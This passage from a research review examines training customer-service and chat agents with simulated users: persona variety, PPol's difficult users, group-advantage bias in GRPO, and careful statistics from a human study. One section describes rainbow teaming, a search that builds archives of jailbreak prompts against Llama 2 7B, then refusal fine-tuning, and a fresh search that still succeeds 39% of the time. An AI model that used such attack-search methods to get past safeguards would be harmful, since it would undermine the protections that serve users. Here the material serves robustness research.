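Using one persona per group doesn't give every persona equal influence. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that when each attempt simply passes or fails, a group's influence on the update is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the pass rate. The square root is 0.50 for the traveller with the long story and about 0.22 for the one with the plain request, so each conversation with the long story counts about 2.3 times as much. Uniform sampling would therefore overweight this rare traveller even more than the table of shares shows.

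The agent also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because all the advantages are zero. With a very hard user, where the success rate is 10%, and groups of four, this happens about 66% of the time. In groups that contain both successes and failures, the average success rate is 29%, so the agent seems to do better with this user than it really does, and its rare successes get advantages that are too small. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this kind of bias.

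### Persona variety in the simulator study

Suh and colleagues trained the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users to see which produced the best assistant. The conversations covered everyday requests, with no tools or company policy. Comparing two of the simulators isolates the effect of personas. In both, a language model played the user after a real user's opening message. One simulator always gave the model the same instructions, while the other chose them at random from a small hand-written pool. The pool included instructions to play an impatient user, one who makes frequent typos, and one who asks for things the assistant can't do.

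Adding these personas made little difference. On WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, the assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of comparisons against the one trained without them, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. When both assistants talked with two simulators that neither had trained with, the one trained with personas scored 80.3 and 76.8 out of 100, about 2 points more than the other assistant.

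Training with a realistic user simulator helped more than training with personas. Suh and colleagues also fine-tuned a simulator on messages from real users in WildChat, and the assistant trained with it won 58.5% of WildBench comparisons with the persona-trained assistant. In a study with 283 people, it won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, while an assistant trained with a plain role-playing simulator won 50.6%, no better than chance. That study didn't include the persona-trained assistant.

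These results suggest that a developer shouldn't expect much from adding a few character descriptions to a role-playing model. They don't rule out a benefit from an archive, because the pool held only a few personas and nobody had selected them for making this assistant fail. The fine-tuned simulator learned from many different people, so it may have been more varied as well as more realistic.

### Training on PPol's users

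*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tests variety in training more directly, though with users that PPol selected for realism and coverage. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations, so the group-scoring problem did not arise. One copy of Gemma-4-31B trained only on conversations with the default simulator, and another trained on a mixture of those and conversations with PPol's users. Both copies had the same amount of data, number of updates and training settings.

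The paper then tested both agents with four difficult types of user from τ-trait. The table gives success rates on the retail tasks.

| Simulated user | No fine-tuning | Default users only | Default and PPol users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.650 | 0.675 | 0.750 |
| Skeptical | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.175 |
| Incoherent | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Impatient | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Confused | 0.200 | 0.275 | 0.400 |
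| Average of the four difficult types | 0.181 | 0.213 | 0.250 |

The average success rate with difficult users rose by 17% in relative terms, from 0.213 to 0.250. If the agents attempted each of the 40 test tasks once with each type of user, as the rates suggest, they succeeded in 40 of 160 conversations, up from 34. Five of the six extra successes were with confused users. When the agents trained on retail and airline tasks together, the gain was 8%, from 0.317 to 0.341, or about six more successes in 240 conversations.

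In a separate airline experiment, the paper reports averages of 0.413 with PPol's users and 0.400 without them. But the four results behind the second figure average 0.338, so either the average or one of the results is wrong. Xie and colleagues also found task-critical errors in τ-trait's simulated users, which add further noise.

### The test with real people

Thirty-six people also tested the two agents, completing 239 chats on 30 retail and airline tasks, 116 with the agent trained only on default users and 123 with the other. They didn't know which agent they were talking to.

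The participants played customers, but they did not see all the facts at the start. After each reply from the agent, cards on the screen suggested a cooperative and a resistant way to continue and gave any details the agent had asked for. The participants wrote their own messages and could ignore the suggestions.

| Measure | Default users only | Default and PPol users |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 29.5% | 36.4% |
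| Participant thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Chats with unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Tool calls per chat | 7.93 | 4.98 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The paper describes the first result as a 23% improvement, which is relative to 29.5%; the absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives confidence intervals for these results. If the chats are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in success runs from about −5 to +19 points, and the interval for unwanted actions runs from a drop of about 17 points to a rise of less than 1. The true uncertainty may be greater because each participant completed several chats.

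The results are all in a plausible direction, and the drop in unwanted actions is fairly strong evidence of a benefit, but the increase in success could easily be due to chance. Speed may also have affected the results, because a chat ended automatically if a reply took more than 90 seconds, and the agent trained only on default users sometimes made very long series of tool calls.

The paper also reports an odds ratio of 2.06 for task success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The percentages in the table give odds of 0.364/0.636 = 0.57 for one agent and 0.295/0.705 = 0.42 for the other, a ratio of about 1.37. The reported ratio is higher because it is stratified by task, meaning it compares the agents within each task and then combines the results.

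The two ratios can differ even if both are correct. Suppose one agent succeeds in 80% of chats on an easy task and 4.8% on a hard one, and a second agent succeeds in 88.9% and 9.1%. The second agent's odds of success are about twice the first's on each task. But if both tasks are equally common, the overall success rates are 42% and 49%, and the odds ratio calculated from those rates is only about 1.3.

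An odds ratio of 2.06 therefore doesn't mean that the agent succeeded twice as often. The estimate is also imprecise, because each agent had only about four chats per task. For unwanted actions, stratifying by task gave a smaller effect, with an odds ratio of 0.62 instead of the 0.50 implied by the percentages. This may be because the agents had somewhat different mixes of tasks.

### Searching again after training

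Samvelyan and colleagues had already trained a model on archives of single prompts, rather than users, in 2024. They ran rainbow teaming 15 times against Llama 2 7B, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. A larger model wrote safe refusals to the prompts from 12 archives, and they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these prompts and refusals. On the 300 prompts from the other three archives, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, as judged by GPT-4.

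The training also protected against PAIR, a different attack method, whose success rate fell from 14% to zero. The model's scores on maths and general knowledge tests fell by less than one percentage point, so the training hadn't simply made it less capable.

But when Samvelyan and colleagues ran rainbow teaming again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. The 300 test prompts closely resembled the training prompts because both came from the same kind of search against the original model, while the new search could look for prompts that still worked against the fine-tuned one. For simulated users, a low failure rate on a retest of the old archive could be just as misleading, so the training loop needs a fresh search.

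### Varied users or only the hardest ones?

None of these studies compares training on a varied archive of users with training on the hardest users alone. PPol's experiment compares varied users with default ones, and Samvelyan and colleagues did not train a second model on attacks from a single-objective search. Zhao and colleagues did make such a comparison in an experiment with robot arms, and training on varied environments worked better.

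*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence for conversations. The researchers made simulated users less forthcoming by removing sentences from their replies, while keeping the task and the user's knowledge the same. These users lowered every agent's success rate. The researchers also trained agents with them, using a share of removed sentences that was fixed, varied between users or followed a curriculum. None of these agents served less forthcoming users better than an agent trained with ordinary simulated users by more than the normal variation between runs.

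With a modified training method, STAGPO, training on less forthcoming users did help. On ToolWOZ, a benchmark of tasks that require tools, a small agent trained this way succeeded with 76.8% of less forthcoming users, 4.8 points more than with GRPO. But an agent that Bao and colleagues trained with STAGPO on ordinary users served less forthcoming users at least as well as one trained on less forthcoming users with GRPO, so the training method mattered at least as much as the choice of users.

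Their users differed only in how much they said, so the experiment can't show what a wider range of tactics would add. A direct test would train three copies of one agent with the same method and number of conversations. One copy would train on the elites of an archive, one on TIPER's hardest persona and one on default users. The developer would then test each copy with real people and with difficult users found by a new search against that copy. An agent trained only on the false approval might learn to distrust genuine approvals too, so the test tasks should include customers whose approval is in the booking record.
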